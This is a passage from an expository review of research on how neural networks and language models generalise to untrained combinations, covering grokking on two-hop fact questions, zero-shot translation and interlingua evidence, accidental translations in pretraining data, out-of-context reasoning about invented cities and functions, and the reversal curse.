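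Du and colleagues then examined whether the model still calculated the sums it had memorised. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output weights to an earlier layer's activations to see what answer the network would give from there. For the examples with wrong answers, layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised digit about 10 per cent. At layer 3, the figures were close to 0 and 100 per cent. The model apparently computed much of the correct sum and then replaced it with the memorised answer.

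An intervention on a second task gave stronger evidence. The model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require identifying Adam's mentor first. When Du and colleagues removed the part of the activations from which a probe could decode the mentor's identity, the model became substantially less likely to give memorised wrong answers, even though the mentor's identity should be irrelevant to them. The effect was smaller than for correct answers to new questions, so the memorised answers depended only partly on the mentor's identity.

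Du and colleagues' results suggest that a network that composes the operations in the arithmetic grid might still carry out the calculation for −2 then −8, and store the deliberately wrong answer as a late correction to it. They studied low rates of wrong answers, between 2 and 10 per cent. With enough wrong answers, the general solution would break down.

### Two-step questions from separately stored facts

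Questions that combine two facts are closer to task pairs than modular addition is, because the network has to use one relation and then another. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, followed how transformers learn such questions over long training runs. They generated an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts per entity and 40,000 in total. Each fact had the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". A composed question links two facts through a shared entity. For instance, if Michelle was born in 1964, the answer to "Barack's wife was born in" is 1964. The shared entity, Michelle, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

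The model trained on every single fact, but Wang and colleagues withheld 5 per cent of the facts from all composed training questions. They could then run two tests:

- New questions about familiar facts, which also occur in other composed training questions.
- Questions about withheld facts, which the model has learned only on their own.

Neither test holds out pairs of relations. The main experiment had about 274,000 composed training questions, or 7.2 for every familiar fact. There are only 40,000 ordered pairs of relations, so nearly all of them occurred in training with other entities. The second test measures whether the model can use its two-step method on facts it has never used in this way.

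An eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new questions about familiar facts had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. Accuracy on these questions became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on questions about withheld facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

The delay on familiar facts became shorter when training contained more composed questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the model had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities while keeping this ratio the same did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the data matters more than its amount. Their explanation, which is compatible with circuit efficiency, is that a memorising network has to store about 40,000 facts and 274,000 composed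 answers, while a two-step network needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Adding more composed questions per fact widens this gap, while adding more entities increases both totals in proportion.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced individual activations with those from a slightly different question and recorded how often the answer changed. They also read the activations with the logit lens. In the trained model, the lower layers look up the first fact and retrieve the intermediate entity by layer 5. The second relation also reaches layer 5, at its own position in the sequence. The upper layers then combine the two to look up the second fact.

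Before grokking, changing the activation that held the intermediate entity had little effect on the answer, but the effect grew as accuracy on new questions rose. The logit lens could already decode the intermediate entity from that activation at the start of this period, when the model was probably still answering from memory. Finding an intermediate result inside a network therefore does not by itself show that the network uses it.

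The circuit also explains why the model failed on withheld facts. A fact used in the second step has to be available in the later layers, as Ramesh and colleagues suggested for functions, and the withheld facts never occurred as a second step in training. Layer 5 still contained the correct intermediate entity and relation for questions about these facts, but the later layers had no stored fact to match them.

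A second task supports this explanation. The model learned each entity's value, such as its age, as a separate fact and then had to compare two entities. It again grokked, but this time it also succeeded on withheld facts. Because neither lookup depends on the other, the model could find both facts in the same lower layers and compare them afterwards. Both tasks combine two facts and appear equally demanding from outside, so only the order of the lookups inside the network explains why the model succeeded on withheld facts in the comparison task but not in the first.

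### A model that only appears to have grokked

Wang and colleagues suggested letting layers share what they store, and found that a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly did better on withheld facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of transformer and the same design, with 40,000 facts, 2,000 of them withheld from composed questions. Training included 18 composed questions per familiar fact, about 95 per cent of those the familiar facts allow.

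This model did learn to answer questions about withheld facts, in three stages. It fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct intermediate entity appeared in its middle layers for questions about withheld facts. It then learned to use that entity to find the answer, and its accuracy stabilised after a million steps.

He and colleagues next changed which composed questions the model saw in training. In a full-coverage version, they combined each withheld fact that the test used as a first step with familiar second facts, and each one that it used as a second step with familiar first facts. The test questions, which combine two withheld facts, stayed out of training. The model now needed only about 300,000 training steps, and the correct intermediate entity still appeared in its middle layers when it answered correctly.

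The version that produced the misleading model used only half of these additions:

1. The experimenters took a withheld fact that the test used as a second step, such as "Michelle was born in 1964".
2. They found a familiar fact that leads to Michelle and added the composed question that joins the two.
3. They did nothing for the withheld facts that the test used as first steps, so the model still saw those only on their own.

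Accuracy on the test questions again rose long after the model had fitted the training data, as it does in grokking. But when the model answered, the logit lens did not find the correct intermediate entity in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this model "fake grokked". Neither its accuracy, which was comparable to that of the others, nor its learning curve showed the difference.

They then taught each model 2,000 new facts about the existing entities. To limit forgetting, they kept training on 8,000 familiar facts and the composed questions those facts could answer. No training question combined a new fact with another fact. This resembles Evans's test with a new name.

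| Composed training questions with withheld facts | Intermediate entity found | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, long training | Yes | Succeeds at once | Fails |
| In both positions | Yes | Succeeds at once | Fails |
| Only as second step | No | Fails | Fails |

The misleading model memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Testing with new facts therefore separated models that the original test could not distinguish. Because this test uses only the models' answers, it is useful even to someone who cannot look inside the network.

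The other two models passed only half of the new test. When the new fact came second, they found the intermediate entity but needed much more training to complete the answer. Sharing weights between layers was evidently not enough to make a newly learned fact available at both steps, possibly because a model learns to retrieve a fact about Michelle from her name as an input symbol, but the second step has to retrieve it from an activation that the model has computed itself.

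He and colleagues conclude that grokking only connects more facts to an existing path and does not introduce a new way of reasoning. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose models changed from stored answers to a two-step method, but the two studies concern different delays. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, models were slow to solve new questions about familiar facts. He and colleagues used so many composed questions that a model should solve such questions almost immediately, and the delay they studied affected only withheld facts. Their conclusion fits a model that has already learned the two-step method, but leaves open how a model learns it when composed questions are scarcer.

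The study is also limited to transformers that share weights between layers, which most current language models don't do. Training runs took over a million steps, so He and colleagues could try only a few combinations of training questions. They don't know which other combinations would produce a misleading model, or why this one did.

Their evidence about the models' internals depends on the logit lens, which can read an intermediate entity only if the network represents it in roughly the same form as an output. The misleading model might have represented Michelle in another form, perhaps one specific to the facts it had trained on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from information found inside a network. The failure on new facts is good evidence that the models differed, but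 it does not show what the misleading model computed instead. Replacing activations, as Wang and colleagues did, could show which parts of the network its answers depended on.

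## Translation between language pairs that were never trained

Translation offers the same kind of test outside artificial tasks, because the number of language pairs grows much faster than the number of languages. There are *n*(*n* − 1) translation directions between *n* languages, so 100 languages give 9,900. A pairwise solution needs a separate mapping for each direction, while a network with a shared representation of meaning, which translation researchers call an interlingua, needs only one mapping into that representation and one out of it per language, or 200 for 100 languages.

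Most of the translations available for training have English on one side. Training on every direction to or from English covers 198 of the 9,900 directions. Each language then occurs as both a source and a target, but no two languages other than English are paired with each other. Portuguese to Spanish is therefore an unspecified pair, and no single trained direction has the same input-output mapping. However, the network could produce that mapping by combining two trained directions, Portuguese to English and then English to Spanish. This possibility makes success on an untrained pair harder to interpret.

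### One network for many languages

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) gave what they believed to be the first demonstration that a single network can translate between a pair of languages it was never trained on. Their recurrent network has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into activations, and a decoder, which produces the translation. All languages share the same weights. The only addition to an ordinary system for one language pair is a marker at the start of the input that names the target language but not the source language.

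The table shows BLEU scores for translation from Portuguese to Spanish. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Trained on Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-pair networks, through English | No | 30.91 |
| One-pair network | Yes | 31.50 |
| Multilingual: Portuguese to English, English to Spanish | No | 21.62 |
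| Multilingual: both languages to and from English | No | 24.75 |
| The same network after a little direct training | Yes | 31.77 |

Both multilingual networks produced usable Spanish, but translating into English and then into Spanish was clearly better. The second multilingual network beat the first, which surprised Johnson and colleagues because its extra training directions had Spanish as a source and Portuguese as a target, the reverse of this test. They took this as a sign of an interlingua. The marker may partly explain the second network's advantage. In the first network's training data, Portuguese always becomes English and English always becomes Spanish, so the network can fit the data without using the marker. In the second network's data, English has two possible targets, so the network has to use the marker at least for English sentences.

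Results were worse for unrelated languages. A larger network trained on twelve translation directions scored 9.14 when translating directly from Spanish to Japanese, and 18.00 when translating through English. Portuguese and Spanish are an easier case because they share many similar words.

A network trained only between English and three Slavic languages scored 16.73 when translating from Ukrainian to Russian. Further training that included this direction, for 3 per cent as long as the original run, raised the score to 29.92, close to the 30.53 of a network trained on the direction from the start. The quick gain suggests that the network could already process Ukrainian and produce Russian, and mostly had to learn to connect the two.

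### Plots that clustered by meaning, and some that did not

Johnson and colleagues also looked for shared representations in the activations. They took a network trained between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and had it translate 74 sentences, available in all three languages, in all six directions, including the untrained ones between Japanese and Korean. At each step of a translation, the decoder receives a context vector, a weighted sum of the encoder's activations. When the researchers projected the 9,978 context vectors into three dimensions, the vectors clustered by meaning. For example, the vectors from translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere lay close together, whatever the source language.

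In the network trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, however, many of the Portuguese-to-Spanish translations formed a large region separate from both trained directions and tended to have lower BLEU scores. Across all the sentences, the correlation between BLEU score and distance from a trained translation of the same sentence was −0.42, so distance accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in scores.

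Johnson and colleagues see strong visual evidence of a shared representation in several networks and conclude that the networks learn a form of interlingua. But the same method showed a partly separate representation in this network. Even the clean clusters are ambiguous, because a network that converted every sentence into something like English would also group sentences by meaning.

### Output in the wrong language

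Many of the poor scores had little to do with meaning. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate between English and German and between English and French, then checked which language it produced in the two untrained directions. The language shares and the BLEU scores below come from test sets of different years.

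| Direction | Output in French | Output in German | Output in English | BLEU | BLEU through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to French | 60% | 25% | 14% | 17.00 | 26.25 |
| French to German | 34% | 54% | 12% | 11.84 | 20.18 |

The network often translated into English or copied the source. On the sentences it translated into the right language, it was only 0.5 points behind translation through English in one direction and 2.7 points behind in the other. Those sentences may have been easier for the network than the rest, but wrong-language output clearly explains much of the gap. The network could read German and write French, but the marker did not reliably make it do both together, so its failure on this untrained pair is little evidence about either ability.

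The likely cause is the training data, in which every German or French sentence has an English translation. "German input means English output" is then as reliable a rule as "use the language that the marker names". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, measured how far networks had learned this unwanted link. Their measure is the mutual information between the source language *i* and the language *z* of the output,

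I(*i*; *z*) = average of log[*p*(*i*, *z*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*z*))],

where *p* is how often a language or combination occurs in the network's translations. I is zero if the output language does not depend on the source language. Take balanced training data that link English with three other languages in both directions. For German to English, *p*(*i*, *z*) is 1/6, *p*(*i*) is 1/6 and *p*(*z*) is 1/2, so the ratio is 2. It is also 2 for every other trained direction, which makes I exactly one bit. That bit is whether the output is English, and the source language alone settles it. Ordinary training rewards a network for learning any regularity in the data, including this one.

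In Gu and colleagues' experiments, scores on untrained pairs fell as this link grew stronger, even while scores on the trained directions were still improving. In one example, a network was supposed to translate a Russian sentence into Chinese, but English words appeared in the translation as training went on, and eventually the whole translation was in English. Settings such as the batch size had little effect on the trained directions but a large effect on the untrained ones. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in other fields.

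One remedy is to train the decoder first without a source sentence, so that it has to rely on the marker to choose a language. On United Nations documents in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, this raised the average score on untrained pairs from 15.0 to 30.6, compared with 37.6 for translation through English. The extra step used only the existing training data, so the network still had no examples of these pairs. Gu and colleagues reached 37.1 with back-translation, in which the network also trains on machine-made translations for the missing pairs. Back-translation is useful in practice, but it adds target outputs for those pairs to the training data, so the score no longer shows how well the network can translate pairs it was never trained on.

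Newer language models can make a similar mistake. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained further only on English maths problems often answered in the wrong language unless the prompt specified one. Training on the same problems in both English and Russian almost eliminated this.

### Forcing the encoder to treat languages alike

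Arivazhagan and colleagues tried to make the representations themselves more alike. They added a term to the loss,

L = translation loss + λΩ,

where Ω is large when the encoder represents a sentence and its translation differently, and λ sets how much this matters. In the simpler version, Ω depends on the angle between summaries of the encoder's activations for the two sentences. In the other, a second network tries to tell English sentences from the rest by their activations, and the encoder learns to prevent it. Both versions use only translations to and from English.

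With the simpler version, the German-to-French score rose from 17.00 to 25.85 and the French-to-German score from 11.84 to 20.18, about the same as translating through English. Scores on the trained directions hardly changed. When the researchers instead limited the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, the untrained directions improved less and scores on the trained ones fell by 2 to 3 points.

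The gain shows that differences between the languages' representations were limiting the network's performance, and that ordinary training had not removed them. In the unmodified network, the representations became more similar at first, but this stopped partway through training. The new loss also corrected the output language, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from better transfer of meaning. On a set of talks in five languages, where the unmodified network already produced the right language, the same method raised the average score from 16.73 to 17.72, which suggests that better transfer of meaning does help, but only slightly.

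The result is also weak evidence that training produces an interlingua on its own, because the researchers imposed the similarity by pulling every language towards English, which they describe as an implicit pivot. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Training a model to map between languages during pre-training improved translations by an average of 2.37 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with adding the bilingual data as ordinary translation exercises.

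### Through English or through meaning

A network could therefore solve an untrained pair by converting Portuguese into an English-like representation and then converting that into Spanish. This is still a general implementation, because it uses the same parts for trained and untrained pairs. It also needs almost as many parts as an interlingua, 198 instead of 200. We therefore can't tell which of the two a network uses from its correct translations or by comparing how many parts each needs.

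More specific observations could help show whether a network translates through English. French and Spanish both have formal and informal words for "you", and English has one. A network that translates through English words loses this distinction, while one with a language-neutral representation could preserve it. Ambiguous English words provide another test. If the Spanish word for a river bank is translated as the French word for a financial bank, the translation has probably gone through English. But an English-like activation can hold more information than an English word, so a network that passes these tests may still rely on English internally.

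Some of Gu and colleagues' scores are consistent with this. After decoder pre-training, their network scored 40.0 from Spanish to French, compared with 38.0 for two separate networks translating through English. From French to Spanish, the scores were 39.3 and 35.7. Direct translation may preserve details that English loses, but it also avoids carrying errors from the first translation into the second, which could explain the difference by itself.

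Gu and colleagues ran a stronger test by removing the English route from the training data. They trained a network only between Spanish and English and between French and German. No sequence of trained directions leads from Spanish to French, so the network cannot translate from one to the other step by step.

| Untrained direction | Ordinary training | With decoder pre-training | Trained on all directions |
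|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to French | 27.5 | 37.1 | 42.0 |
| French to Spanish | 29.5 | 34.9 | 40.0 |
| German to English | 23.7 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| English to German | 14.3 | 21.5 | 27.0 |

This is the clearest behavioural evidence here that success does not depend on a chain of trained translations. It is surprising given Schug and colleagues' theory, which predicts that a student network will probably fail to combine modules from two unconnected halves of the training set. But the two halves may be connected in another way. All four languages share one vocabulary of word fragments, so names, numbers and similar words occur in both halves. The data also come from the European Parliament, where many sentences exist in several languages. In the version with English as a link, Gu and colleagues removed these overlapping sentences, which also cut the data by more than half. The Spanish-to-French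 score fell only from 36.7 to 33.2, so the overlap was not essential in that version.

They also trained a network on a chain of languages (German, English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch), with examples only between neighbouring languages. Translating from German to Dutch one link at a time scored 18.3, while translating directly scored 24.0. If the network went through every language internally, it would have to lose much less at each step than it does when it writes out each translation.

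Language models can also use English as an intermediate step in the text they write. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), AI agents that use software tools translated a task into English, planned in English and then answered. When the experimenters removed the English step but kept the reasoning the same length, the three models that used English heavily behaved less consistently across languages, while the one that used it least did not. The models followed an instruction to reason in the task's own language less than 1 per cent of the time. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that asking a model to translate through English helps with distant language pairs. A correct answer in another language may therefore depend on two familiar steps, as with the written intermediate results in earlier sections.

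### What interventions changed inside language models

When a model gives its answer directly, researchers can use interventions to look for the route it took. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with single words in Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers. The model translated "book" from German to Italian in one run and "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

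| Layer of the replaced activation | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| Later layers | "book" in Italian |

At this position, the model determines the output language before the word's meaning arrives, and intervening in the middle layers can change the language without changing the meaning. When the researchers instead replaced activations at the source word, they changed the meaning and kept the language, so the model output "book" in Chinese.

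These results could also come from a pairwise solution, in which the model forms a French version of the concept and then applies a French-to-Chinese mapping. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts with five different input languages and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese run. A mapping specific to French should work less well on this mixture, but the model became more likely to give the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not have this effect. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

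This is good evidence against a separate mapping for each pair, at least for simple words. It does not show that the shared representation is language-neutral. If the model represented the concept in an English-like form whatever the input language, the average would also be English-like and would work just as well. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the logit lens showed English words in the middle layers before the target language appeared. Their prompts also contained five examples of French-to-Chinese translation, so the experiment tested how the model implements translation, not whether it can translate a pair without being shown examples.

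Anthropic's researchers studied the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and then changed three groups of them:

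- Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The model therefore used the same parts in all three languages. For the synonym swap, however, the researchers had to raise the new features to six times their normal strength, so the model's response may not reflect how it ordinarily works.

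The sharing was also incomplete. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents, which depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default. They add that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

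Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between translations of the same paragraph than a smaller model did, especially for languages with different scripts. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, and the first and last layers were mostly language-specific.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different proportions of English and found shared representations even without English or any other dominant language. English may therefore bias a shared representation toward itself without being the reason it forms.

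In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), a model's ability in each language separately predicted how well it translated, while effects specific to a language pair predicted this only weakly. The attention heads that mattered most for translation also mattered for producing grammatical sentences in a single language. Neither result would be expected if the model had a separate solution for each language pair. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared how six models represent negation when they translate from English into Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The activation direction for negation was nearly identical for all three targets, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9896, where 1 means the same direction. Steering the models along these directions also had similar effects. This shows that the representation hardly depends on the target language, but not how much it depends on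 the source language, which was always English.

### Translations that nobody meant to include

Researchers chose which language pairs to train in the translation systems of 2016 and 2019. They don't have that control over models trained on web text, because web pages often contain translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examines the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for text in which English occurs beside one of 44 other languages. No translation examples had been deliberately added to that data.

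About 1.4 per cent of the documents or document fragments in PaLM's data contained two languages, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one sentence with its translation. These yielded more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, with thousands or more for every language. The pairs were good enough to train a translation system from scratch. A system trained on 3.3 million French–English pairs from this data scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same amount of standard data.

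To measure how much these accidental translations matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on data in which other bilingual text replaced the text that contained translations. The table gives average BLEU for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | All data | Translations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
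| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Only 0.5 per cent of the training examples contained translations, but replacing them more than halved the smaller model's score when the prompt had no examples. The larger model's score fell much less. It may have learned to translate from weaker evidence, such as words that languages share, or made better use of translations that the filter missed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on text that the filter classed as entirely English still scored 17.3 without examples, but it could translate only from languages written in the Latin script.

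PaLM's training data therefore contained translations between English and each of the 44 languages, so none of these directions was untrained. The audit did not cover pairs without English, so it doesn't show whether Portuguese ever appeared beside Spanish. It also detected only whole translated sentences, so it would miss dictionary entries and words explained in brackets, which are just what a model needs for single-word tests like those of Dumas and colleagues.

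Translations can get into training data even when researchers try to leave them out. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on separate texts in nine languages with no deliberate parallel data, and still found small amounts that had got in by accident. The timing of translation data can also matter. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received all its translation data at the start of training learned to translate between English and Chinese, then lost the ability completely once those data ran out. So a model's failure on a pair does not prove that the pair was missing from its training data.

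*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test, because it compares models trained from scratch with and without bilingual documents. Removing these documents, which made up less than 2 per cent of the data, made translation much worse but barely changed performance on other tasks that require understanding or reasoning across languages. Models can apparently transfer knowledge between languages and still translate poorly. If so, finding shared features inside a model is not enough to predict that it will translate between two languages that never appeared together in its training data.

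## Language models asked for uses of facts and functions that were never trained

Researchers can regain some control over what a language model has seen by fine-tuning it on invented material, such as a made-up person or a function with a random name. This material can't have appeared in pretraining, the model's earlier training on general text. The researchers then ask the model for the material in a form that fine-tuning left out. For example, they might train a model only to predict a function's outputs, then ask it to write the function's definition. The model learned to define other functions during pretraining, so the new function and the request for a definition form an unspecified pair.

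This design prevents the model from recalling a memorized answer, but pretraining can still help in other ways. The model has already learned geography, arithmetic and many facts about real things, and the results depend heavily on how much of the task this knowledge covers.

### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No example gave the real name or country of any of the five places.

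The researchers then asked the models which city each name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. The models also had to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries. They gave the right food a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess.

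Several controls make these results hard to explain by chance or copying. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so a model could not succeed by naming a nearby city. Each distance contained a random error of up to 200 kilometres, which prevented exact matches with figures memorised in pretraining. The researchers also checked how often a model answered "Paris" when asked about one of the other four places, because a model that always said "Paris" would otherwise get credit for a guess.

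A single distance does not identify a city, so the models must have combined many examples. They already knew from pretraining where Paris is and what people eat there. Perhaps fine-tuning only attached the new name to the existing representation of Paris, which would give the right distances with little change to the weights. The models' success would then depend on using the same representation for distances and for food, but that representation would have come from pretraining.

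The failures are consistent with this explanation. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues attribute these errors to a bias toward famous cities acquired in pretraining. They chose five famous cities to avoid the problem, so the 56 per cent figure is probably too high for cities in general.

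In another task, each training example was a single flip of a named coin. Some models were trained on coins that landed on one side 70 per cent of the time, and others on coins that did so 80 per cent of the time. Telling these biases apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which bias a coin had, every model preferred the answer 80 per cent, but those trained on 80 per cent coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models from the size of this preference, so the models had kept information about the difference that their preferred answers did not show.

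### Defining, inverting and composing functions

In the experiment on functions, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs for whole numbers from −99 to 98. Training included about 13 examples of each combination of function and input, so the model could have predicted well from a stored table of answers.

Asking for a definition is a stronger test, because no training example contained one. The models could define most of the simple functions, but they struggled with more complex ones that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3*x* + 2. They defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5. They often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number but not which one.

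A fine-tuned model might store a function's outputs as a table, then recall some of them when asked and work out the definition on the spot. To see how plausible this is, the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. This model did worse overall than the fine-tuned models, which suggests that they had worked out the functions during training. The evidence is indirect, since fine-tuning used far more examples and the researchers did not try to improve the prompts.

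Pretraining could also have made the task easier, because simple functions such as *x* − 1 are common in ordinary text and code. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with less familiar functions, such as *x* + 883, and the models could still define and invert them. So the models did not need to have seen the particular function before. However, adding a constant is still a familiar kind of function, and the models only had to find the constant.

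In the test closest to the earlier experiments on operations, the models had to apply one new function and then another. This was so difficult that the researchers trained the models on combinations of eight of the functions, then tested them on combinations of the rest, which they had seen only one at a time. Accuracy beat the baseline by just 6 per cent for applying two functions in turn, and by 20 per cent for adding or subtracting their outputs.

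Even the 6 per cent may overstate how well the models composed functions. One of the nine functions in this test was the identity, which returns its input unchanged. If the test chose functions evenly, about a fifth of the combinations included the identity and so needed only one real operation. Composition was also one of the few tests where examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning.

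The results therefore depend on what was new. Stating a definition or finding an inverse applies a familiar skill to one new function, while composition requires the model to use two new functions together. Newer experiments that apply a familiar skill to something new have also succeeded. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code can state that the code they write is insecure. Here, too, the model learned the concept it needs for its answer in pretraining.

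### Facts that work in only one direction

Inverting a function means going from output to input after training only from input to output. Models fail at a similar task with facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description for others. Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. The table shows how often the largest model (175 billion parameters) gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

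| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to the scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse order, where the scores were zero, the model's probabilities also showed no sign of partial learning. When a question contained the description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

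The experimenters included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. They also varied the model's size and the training settings, and enlarged the dataset from about 3,000 to 40,000 examples. None of this worked. But a model can deduce "B is A" if the prompt contains "A is B", so the models were able to reverse a statement but could not apply that ability to a fact stored in their weights.

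Because the celebrities were invented, pretraining could not supply the missing direction. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that the dataset also paired names and descriptions at random, to avoid conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. Tests on real people cannot rule out help from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they asked for the child in the resulting pairs, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. Some of those successes may come from text that mentions the parent first. Some failures may occur because developers trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals, although models without such training showed the same imbalance.

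A possible explanation is that training on "A is B" changes the representation of A so that it leads to B, but creates no pressure to change the representation of B. *DiffER* (2026) describes a transformer's feed-forward layers, the small networks that follow attention, as one-way memories, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse. If so, the fact is stored with A, and a question that mentions only B does not retrieve it. A general ability to reverse statements doesn't help, because the model hasn't retrieved the statement it would need to reverse.

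Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why their models could nevertheless invert functions. The functions followed simple rules, whereas nothing about Daphne Barrington predicts which film she directed. The models could also use what they had learned about inverse functions in pretraining. A model that has learned that a function adds 883 can subtract 883 to recover the input, without having stored each input-output pair in both directions.

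Some changes to training do help models answer reversed questions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. This shows that the architecture can store a fact in both directions. But, like back-translation, reverse training adds the missing direction to the training data.

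The pretraining objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, whose pretraining includes filling in blanks within a text, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama, which learns to predict the next token, scored zero. A special fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

The original failure persists in recent work on small models. Ma, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts in one direction, and it still scored close to zero on reversals (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026). Adding a data recipe they call an identity bridge raised this to 50 per cent. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the problem with this recipe, so the usual failure comes from what training leads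 a model to learn, not from a limit on what it can represent.

The test requires statements that stay valid when A and B are swapped, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some do not. For example, "Daphne is a director" does not imply that every director is Daphne, so a model that does not reverse it is right. Berglund and colleagues' descriptions avoid this problem because each fitted only one person.

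### Two facts learned separately

A model may also have to retrieve one fact and use it to find another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The model had to say where Russ's spouse was born without writing any intermediate steps.

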